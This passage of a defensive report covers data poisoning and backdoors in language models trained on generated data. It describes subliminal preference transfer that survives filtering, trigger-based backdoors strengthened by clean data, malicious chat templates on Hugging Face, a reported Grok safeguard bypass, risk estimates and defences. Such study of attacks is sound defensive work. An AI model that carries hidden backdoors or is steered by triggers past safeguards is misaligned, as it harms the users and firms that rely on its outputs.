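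Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations from human writing, so a slight slant in wording or emphasis can push many of them toward the same target. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such a slant, transferred the preference better than narrow ones. For example, one of the pro-British teacher's answers listed "bin liners" among party supplies. If this explanation is right, these data, unlike the number lists, have a faint connection to the target, but it is too diffuse for anyone to pinpoint.

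### Which defences did the preference survive?

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven ways of cleaning the data, including removing examples at random as a control. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four targets after each defence, with Gemma 3 as the teacher.

| Defence | Students | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 51% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random | All four | 56% |
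| Remove examples with suspiciously frequent words | All four | 52% |
| The same, with clean answers from the same teacher for comparison | All four | 53% |
| Have a language model look for suspicious themes | All four | 53% |
| Tell that model the attacker's method and target | All four | 48% |
| Have another model rewrite every answer | All four | 36% |
| None | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63% |
| Four statistical methods that look for unusual groups of examples | GPT-4.1 Mini | 50–63% |
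| A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison | GPT-4.1 Mini | 32% |

Rewriting was the most effective defence that a real victim could use, but it didn't always help. It changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", yet GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom 44% of the time, as often as without the defence. The classifier stopped the attack for one target, Stalin, but not for the other three, and a real defender would have no labelled examples of the poison to train it on.

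The word filters and language models flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The basic versions of both caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word, so the low rate was not simply due to poor tools.

The test was especially hard for defences that detect poisoned examples as an unusual minority, because every example in these datasets was poisoned and there was no clean majority for comparison. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

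### Can a defender trace the responsible examples?

Data attribution estimates how much a training example contributed to a particular behaviour, without considering the example's meaning. It compares the change that the example makes to the model's weights with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three such methods on number lists that carried animal preferences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026).

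The results varied by animal and model. For a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, removing the highest-scoring examples made the student name dogs less often than the original model did. The same method was much less effective for elephants on the same model. On an OLMo model, scores for whole examples were almost useless for every animal except dogs.

Masking individual tokens generally worked better than removing whole examples, probably because the signal lies in a few tokens scattered across many lists. Divergence tokens were usually the best guide, but finding them requires extra teachers with different preferences, which a victim wouldn't normally have.

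All of these methods also require the defender to know what to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues used a model that had already acquired the preference to score the data against answers that named the target animal. They tested only unconditional preferences. A defender tracing a backdoor this way would probably need to know both the trigger and the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights, without using the training data.

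### Triggered preferences and audits

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, which they call a password, although it is a topic. They poisoned half of its 50,000 examples so that the model would favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. All four student models named Catholicism more often after a mention of Reagan than after an unrelated word. The two defences tested on this version, the fully informed language model and rewriting, did not remove the effect.

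This is evidence of a true backdoor, but an imprecise one, because mentioning the United States also made the students somewhat more likely to name Catholicism. The reverse backdoor, with Catholicism as the trigger and a preference for Reagan as the target, worked much less well, so an attacker can't assume that every pair of trigger and target will work.

The researchers tried to detect the attacks by auditing the finished models. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interrogates another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores for both the unconditional preference and the backdoor. Direct questions about the models' loyalties and favourite things revealed more. A judge model flagged a problem in every test of the models with an unconditional preference for Reagan, compared with 30% of tests of a clean Gemma model. But it identified the problem as bias in only 0% to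 60% of cases, depending on the student model.

Direct questions worked less well on the backdoored models. The judge flagged 80% of tests for Gemma but only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo, compared with 10% for the clean model. The judge never identified the backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, which is unsurprising because the questions did not contain the trigger.

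### Clean data can bring out a backdoor

A victim who can't find the poison and dilutes it with trusted data as a precaution can make the backdoor much stronger. This happened in the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues described earlier, and their main experiment shows the same effect in data that contain no sign of the target behaviour.

Researchers told a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain first name, the trigger. A student model with the same base model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the Qwen model had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the trigger name and on none of the others. In a similar test with a Gemma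 model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

More training does not explain the difference. The student still never answered in German when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as training on the full mixture took. Even when it trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

This is also a true backdoor, and a far stronger one than Dubiński and colleagues obtained from text, probably because the trigger appeared in the training prompts. Someone reading the data could have noticed that one name came up often, but nothing in the answers would have connected that name with German.

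Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean ones. *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed about 0.06, however much clean data the victim adds.

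The formula is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain, for instance, why the Gemma model learned the backdoor without any clean data when there were 50,000 or more poisoned lists. But the experiments support its prediction about similarity. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions.

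The firm's clean data would closely resemble any poisoned data, since both consist of answers to customers. Suppose the generator followed a hidden instruction whenever a message came from someone with a certain first name. The contrast with the thousands of answers to everyone else would tie the behaviour to that name. As in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the firm's model would probably need to share the generator's base model.

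Clarke and colleagues also showed that, because of this effect, a firm could train a trial model on a suspicious batch of data alone, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by adding the batch to its main dataset. They suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining data from several sources, but have not tested this.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

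The success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered instead for their unconditional preference. In smaller datasets designed to promote Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, a poisoned share of 40% in both cases. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result from Schrodi and colleagues, who nearly eliminated the subliminal transfer of a preference by taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher.

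The conflict probably arises because clean examples train a model against an unconditional preference but not against a backdoor. When a model is learning to favour Catholicism everywhere, each clean answer also teaches it to respond without that slant. But clean examples that lack a backdoor's trigger leave the model's response to the trigger intact, as in the yellow-square example.

Clarke and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had exceeded 90%. Names no longer distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones, so the clean data no longer helped the attacker.

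How much the model learns from each example probably matters too. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents openly showed the target behaviour, whereas a model learns very little from a short answer with a faint pro-British slant. A hidden signal doesn't always require a large share of the data, though. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, but those prompts contained the trigger.

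The training stage may explain other differences. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr on training from human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers. Poisoning less than about 5% of those comparisons failed to create a backdoor that worked on all requests, even though the attack used a trigger. Clarke and colleagues' own backdoor weakened when training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack succeeded with a far smaller share of poison, so results from fine-tuning may not apply to pretraining, or vice versa.

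In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on number lists from a teacher model that agreed with users' false statements. The student began to do the same at about 250 lists, which is also the number of documents in Souly and colleagues' study. But the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned lists or on their share of the training data, because Vir and Bhatnagar never mixed in clean lists and the poisoned share was always 100%.

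None of these studies varied both the number and the share for a preference and a backdoor in the same model at the same training stage. Until someone does, the firm can reasonably expect trusted data to weaken a hidden preference, but shouldn't rely on it to weaken a backdoor.

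## How should an organisation judge the real risk?

A backdoor from an outside source harms an organisation only if seven conditions all hold:

1. An attacker has compromised the source.
2. The organisation uses that source.
3. The organisation's prompts bring out the poison. (A finished dataset skips this step.)
4. Enough of the poison survives filtering and mixing with other data.
5. The downstream model learns the backdoor.
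6. Someone presents the trigger to the model after deployment.
7. The model's response does real harm.

Researchers usually assume several of these in their experiments. Sumit and colleagues, for example, poisoned their own teacher models and put the trigger in 5% of the prompts, so their results mostly show whether the student model learns the backdoor. The risk to any one firm can therefore be very small even when the attack success rate in a paper is 90%.

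### Why each chance depends on the ones before it

The chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(C_1)\times P(C_2 \mid C_1)\times P(C_3 \mid C_1, C_2)\times\cdots\times P(C_7 \mid C_1,\ldots,C_6)$$

where *C*₁ to *C*₇ are the conditions and the bar means "given that". Each estimate has to assume that all the earlier conditions already hold. Multiplying seven separate averages gives the wrong answer if the conditions are linked.

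Suppose half of all attackers use a rare string as the trigger and half use a common topic. The firm's prompts never bring out the rare-string poison, but they bring out the topic poison 60% of the time. Someone presents the rare string to the finished model in 20% of cases, while customers always raise the topic. Across both kinds of attack, the poison appears 30% of the time on average and someone presents the trigger 60% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives 18%, but the true chance of both is 30%, because the poison appears only in topic attacks, where customers always present the trigger.

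Whether a dataset is poisoned can also affect whether a firm uses it, because an attacker can make poisoned data more attractive. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned data that raise a model's score on a published benchmark while planting a backdoor, and reports that the data did both across three tasks and five attack scenarios. A firm that chooses its data by benchmark score may therefore pick a poisoned dataset more often than a clean one.

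Some links between the stages of an attack lower the risk. A model often learns less per example from poison that a filter misses, as with the faint pro-British slant in Draganov and colleagues' data. A model is therefore probably less likely to learn from poison that has survived a good filter than from poison in general.

### Two attackers and one firm

Suppose the firm downloads a generator to answer its 50,000 customer questions. One possible attacker is a publisher who releases a poisoned generator. Another is a web-page poisoner, who plants pages hoping that the honest developer of a popular generator will collect them as training data. Both choose product returns as the trigger, because customers will ask about returns anyway. The numbers below are illustrative, and the ranges show how far a reasonable person might disagree with them.

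| Condition, given all those above it | Publisher | Range | Web-page poisoner | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has compromised a generator the firm might use | 2% | 0.1–10% | 20% | 5–50% |
| The firm uses it | 10% | 3–30% | 30% | 15–50% |
| The firm's prompts bring out the poison | 50% | 10–90% | 1% | 0.01–10% |
| Enough survives filtering and mixing | 60% | 30–90% | 60% | 30–90% |
| The firm's model learns the backdoor | 50% | 20–90% | 20% | 5–60% |
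| Someone presents the trigger | 90% | 60–100% | 90% | 60–100% |
| The response does harm | 30% | 10–60% | 30% | 10–60% |
| **All seven** | **about 1 in 12,000** | | **about 1 in 51,000** | |

For the web-page poisoner, "compromised" means only that the planted pages have entered the generator's training data. The table's 1% is the product of an assumed 2% chance that the backdoor survives the developer's filters and assistant training, and a 50% chance that the firm's questions then elicit it. The 2% is low because Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive assistant training, but it could easily be wrong because those models were small.

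Halving any estimate halves the result, so the most important estimate is the one with the widest range in proportion to its size. For the publisher, that is the chance that a poisoned generator is among the firm's options. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% changes the result from about 1 in 247,000 to 1 in 2,500. For the web-page poisoner, it is the chance that the firm's prompts bring out the poison, which can change the result from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 5,000. At the top of that range, the web-page poisoner is the greater threat. The estimate of harm can change either result only sixfold.

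When many firms use the same generator, their risks are also correlated. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 firms like this one use the same generator. There is a 20% chance that the planted pages reach its training data and, if they do, a 2% chance that the backdoor survives into the finished generator, so there is a 0.4% chance that all 3,000 firms are using a poisoned generator. If they are, each has a 1.6% chance of being harmed, and about 49 would be. If the firms' risks were independent, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one victim and almost no chance of dozens. Instead, there is a 99.6% chance of none and a 0.4% chance of about 49 at once. One firm could reasonably spend little on a risk of 1 in 51,000, but the generator's developer or an insurer has to plan for about 49 victims at once.

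### What attackers have done so far

Documented attacks on public model repositories have mostly used ordinary malware, hidden in the files around a model and not in its weights. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes nullifAI, a case in which the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened infected computers to remote commands. In March 2026 someone uploaded a supposed Qwen2 model that contained no weights, only a small program that did the same thing. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, people downloaded it 108 times in three days, and every scanner on the platform had either passed it or not yet checked it.

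In May 2026 an attacker copied the description of an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text, and added a script that installed password-stealing software. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attacker probably inflated the count to win users' trust. Download numbers are therefore poor evidence that a source is safe or of how many people an attack has reached.

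The largest search came in November 2026, when a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attacker added a malicious program after the weights at the end of the model file. The attacker also altered the chat template, the text that formats each conversation for the model, so that every answer began with a command to extract and run the program. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command.

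That campaign is still relevant to synthetic data, even though the model's weights were not the problem. If a firm had used the model to generate training data, the attacker's command would have appeared at the start of every example. Anyone reading the data would have noticed it, but a malicious template can be subtler. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 model files on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates and warns that a template can change a model's answers depending on what the user types. Such a template would have the same effect as a backdoor without any training, although it is much easier to inspect than weights because it is readable text.

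Attackers have also poisoned training data, but the recorded cases are not backdoors because they involved no trigger. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels training-data poisoning "Realized" but the poisoning of a model's weights only "Demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, which republishes MITRE's material, lists two incidents. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write abusive messages. In 2020, investigators found that someone had flooded a malware-sharing site with altered copies of one ransomware program. The site still classed the copies as ransomware, even though some no longer ran.

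The closest example of a real backdoor from public text may have been an accident. *Training data poisoning*, by the security company Lakera, reports that when xAI released Grok 4, typing a certain social-media handle made the model drop its safeguards. Lakera thinks the likely cause was the many posts in the training data that shared ways around such safeguards. Lakera inferred this from outside xAI, which may have another explanation.

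ExecutiveGov mentions a pro-Russian network of websites that has tried to make chatbots repeat its propaganda, and chatbots do cite its pages. But a chatbot can cite a page found through a web search, so the citations don't show that the pages influenced its training.

### Demonstrations

Some accounts count researchers' demonstrations as attacks. In Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT*, two employees of Mithril Security altered an open model so that it spread misinformation on one subject and performed normally on others, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page said the model was for research but did not disclose the alteration. People downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh believed that most of them knew what it was. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article about hidden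 backdoors by the security company AISLE, nevertheless cites the demonstration as proof that such attacks have already happened "in the wild".

In another demonstration in July 2026, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear made an open model write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. The result is evidence that an attacker who controls the training can plant harmful behaviour cheaply, but it doesn't show whether anyone would then choose the model, or whether the behaviour would pass to another model through generated text.

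A blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), describes something closer to the supply-chain threat. Its writer claims to have uploaded a programming dataset with 50 backdoored examples among 1,000 clean ones that stayed online for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. The original page has disappeared, and nobody appears to have confirmed the story. Even if it is true, the downloads don't show that anyone trained a model on the data.

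### What does the lack of known cases show?

None of these records describes a malicious attacker who planted a backdoor in a generator and reached someone else's model through it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such an attack is to be discovered. If ten attacks had happened, each with a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that the public would know of none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance of discovery, it would be about 0.1%. The lack of cases is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious damage, but weak evidence against a few well-hidden ones.

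The chance of discovering a backdoor is probably low. Düzgün's tool scans for hidden programs and suspicious templates, so it would miss a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise describes malware scanning as a first line of defence but treats backdoors in the weights as a subtler problem.

There are also reasons to think that such attacks are in fact rare. A criminal who steals passwords profits as soon as a victim runs the malware, while one who plants a backdoor in a generator benefits only if all the remaining conditions hold, perhaps months later. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, adds that researchers usually plant backdoors through cheap fine-tuning, and that nobody is likely to put such crudely altered models into production. This argument applies less to a state or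 company that can afford to produce a good backdoored model.

### Which safeguard addresses which condition?

No single safeguard covers all seven conditions, and some that work against the publisher are useless against the web-page poisoner.

| Safeguard | What it makes less likely | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin and signatures | Use of a fake or altered source | Poison that was there before signing |
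| Choosing one's own prompts | Prompts that bring out the poison | Topics the firm has to ask about |
| A second, independent generator | Poison that survives filtering | Poison that both generators share |
| Multi-teacher training | A model that learns the backdoor | Behaviour that enough sources teach |
| Comparison with a model trained without the source | Deployment of a backdoored model | Triggers that the tests don't contain |
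| An audit after training | Deployment of a backdoored model | Long or unexpected triggers |
| Limits on what the model may do | Serious harm | Harm done by words alone |

A **signature** can reveal a fake or altered file, but not poison that was there before signing. Suppose the firm accepts only signed generators from developers it already knows, and this cuts its chance of using the publisher's poisoned one from 10% to 1%. The risk from the publisher then falls to about 1 in 123,000. The risk from the web-page poisoner doesn't change, because the honest developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned generator.

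Keeping to one recorded version of a file also helps. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese report on the November case, says that the attacker published two models in mid-month with the malware already inside but no means of starting it, then added the altered template in an update on 26 November. A firm that had kept the original version would have avoided the malicious command, though the dormant program would still have been in its files. Records of origin also help after an attack, because a firm that has noted which generator wrote each answer can remove the bad ones and retrain.

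**Choosing its own prompts** protects the firm against the accomplice who sends 300 questions through the contact form. It does little against an attack that targets questions about returns, since a shop's assistant has to learn about them. For models that operate software or browse the web, prompts are only part of the input. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with the environment in which such a model collects its training examples, so a developer could write every task itself and still end up with a trigger in the data. The paper also reports that off-the-shelf guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, failed to detect poisoned training data.

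**A second generator** helps most if the firm sends it the same questions and compares the answers. If 600 of one generator's answers discourage refunds and the other's don't, a reviewer can see the pattern without knowing what the attacker wanted. Splitting the questions between the two would leave about 300 poisoned answers, more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Unpoisoned generators also give different answers to many questions, so the reviewer will have to read a lot of harmless differences. It is also hard to establish that two generators are independent when developers train on each other's output. Generators with different names may both have been trained on Qwen's output or on the same poisoned web pages.

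**Limits on what the model may do** reduce the damage a backdoor can cause, even if every other safeguard has failed. For example, a person might have to approve each refund, and the assistant might have no access to stored passwords. But the assistant could still talk customers out of asking for refunds.

### Training only on what several sources agree on

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require finding the poisoned data. It assumes that a developer has data for the same task from several sources and knows which source each example came from. The developer trains a separate teacher model on each source's data, starting from the same base model. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and the developer trains a fresh student model only on those answers.

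To choose each token, the simplest version takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}$$

Here *π*ᵢ(*v*) is teacher *i*'s probability for token *v*, and the sum runs over every possible token *u*. Suppose a poisoned teacher gives the attacker's word 90% and an ordinary word 10%, while a clean teacher gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. The lowest values are 0.1% and 10%, which rescale to about 1% and 99%. Averaging the two teachers would give the attacker's word 45%. Another version changes the base model's probability only if every teacher has moved in the same direction.

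Narang and colleagues tested whether the student kept a useful behaviour that all the sources taught while losing the unwanted ones. The useful behaviour was ending each answer with a joke in two tests and recognising what a user wants in the third. The base model recognised this correctly 65.8% of the time.

| Unwanted behaviour | Useful behaviour in the student | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
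|---|---|---|
| A fixed opening word, different for each source | 94.1% | 0 of 320 answers |
| A hidden preference for pandas or eagles, taught through number lists | 86.2% | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Bad medical advice | 86.4–87.5% | 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

The medical result held even when three of the four teachers had trained on bad advice, because all four must agree on a change and any one can block it. But all four had trained on identical examples of the useful task. Real vendors' data would differ in many harmless ways, and requiring all four to agree could then remove useful behaviour too. When Narang and colleagues left the jokes out of one source in four, the student's teachers produced no jokes in 128 answers under this rule. When only three had to agree, they produced jokes in 104. However, the looser rule also let through more bad medical advice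 as more teachers were trained on it. Harmful answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad teacher to 13 in 80 with two and 36 in 80 with three.

None of the tests involved a trigger. The method should in principle block a backdoor that only one source teaches, since the other teachers will respond normally to a trigger they have never seen. It offers no protection if two vendors bought their answers from the same poisoned generator, or if one attacker poses as several vendors, a weakness that Narang and colleagues acknowledge. They also haven't tested the method against an attacker who knows the rule and designs data to get around it. The method therefore depends on good records of where the data came from, and it requires an extra round of training for every source.

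### Testing the finished model

A firm can train one model with the suspect source and another without it, then compare their answers to the same questions. This should reveal a general bias, or a backdoor whose trigger is a topic the questions cover. The firm needs to include the rest of its data in both training runs, because Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor appeared only after they added clean examples. If the trigger is a rare string, the two models will probably answer every ordinary question the same way.

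In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied auditors who have no such comparison. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Someone inspecting a downloaded generator is usually in this position. A firm auditing its own model is better off because it can look at its data.

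The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. They included the real trigger in the list, and it stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger, never found it. They instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

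The simple method is less practical than it sounds, because a real auditor doesn't know the trigger and can't make sure it is on the list. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. That is feasible if the trigger is a single token, but there are about 8 × 10²¹ possible five-token triggers from the same list. Hughes and colleagues also tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which an auditor would have to guess. Most of their models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, a much higher share than in many of the attacks described earlier.

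They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but poisoning often left other traces. Some models scored very differently on a test of truthfulness, and some became easy to jailbreak even without the trigger. An auditor who sees such signs has a reason to reject a model even without finding the backdoor.

### What official guidance and law ask for

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the fullest official advice on outside data. It recommends that organisations record where data came from and every later change in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises them should sign the revision. Before taking in a dataset, an organisation should check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material.

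The guidance also covers models from other companies. It warns that bad data can affect the model trained on it and later models that rely on that model. Developers of general-purpose models should be able to say what data they used and certify that none of it was known to be compromised. Buyers should "strongly consider" requiring such a certificate from suppliers of datasets and models. The certificate gives limited assurance because it covers only known compromises, so a developer who had unknowingly collected a poisoned web page could sign it truthfully.

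NIST's taxonomy is not binding, but it helps in judging a supplier's claims about its defences. It notes that data cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data, and that methods for reconstructing a trigger generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. One method of inspecting finished models requires the defender to train thousands of others for comparison. Most of these defences were designed for image classifiers, so a supplier who cites them for a language model should have separate evidence that they work on language models.

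Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components used in training. The article doesn't prescribe particular methods, such as signatures or audits. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An ordinary customer-service assistant would usually not count as high-risk, but a model that screens job applicants would, even if both developers bought their training answers in the same way.
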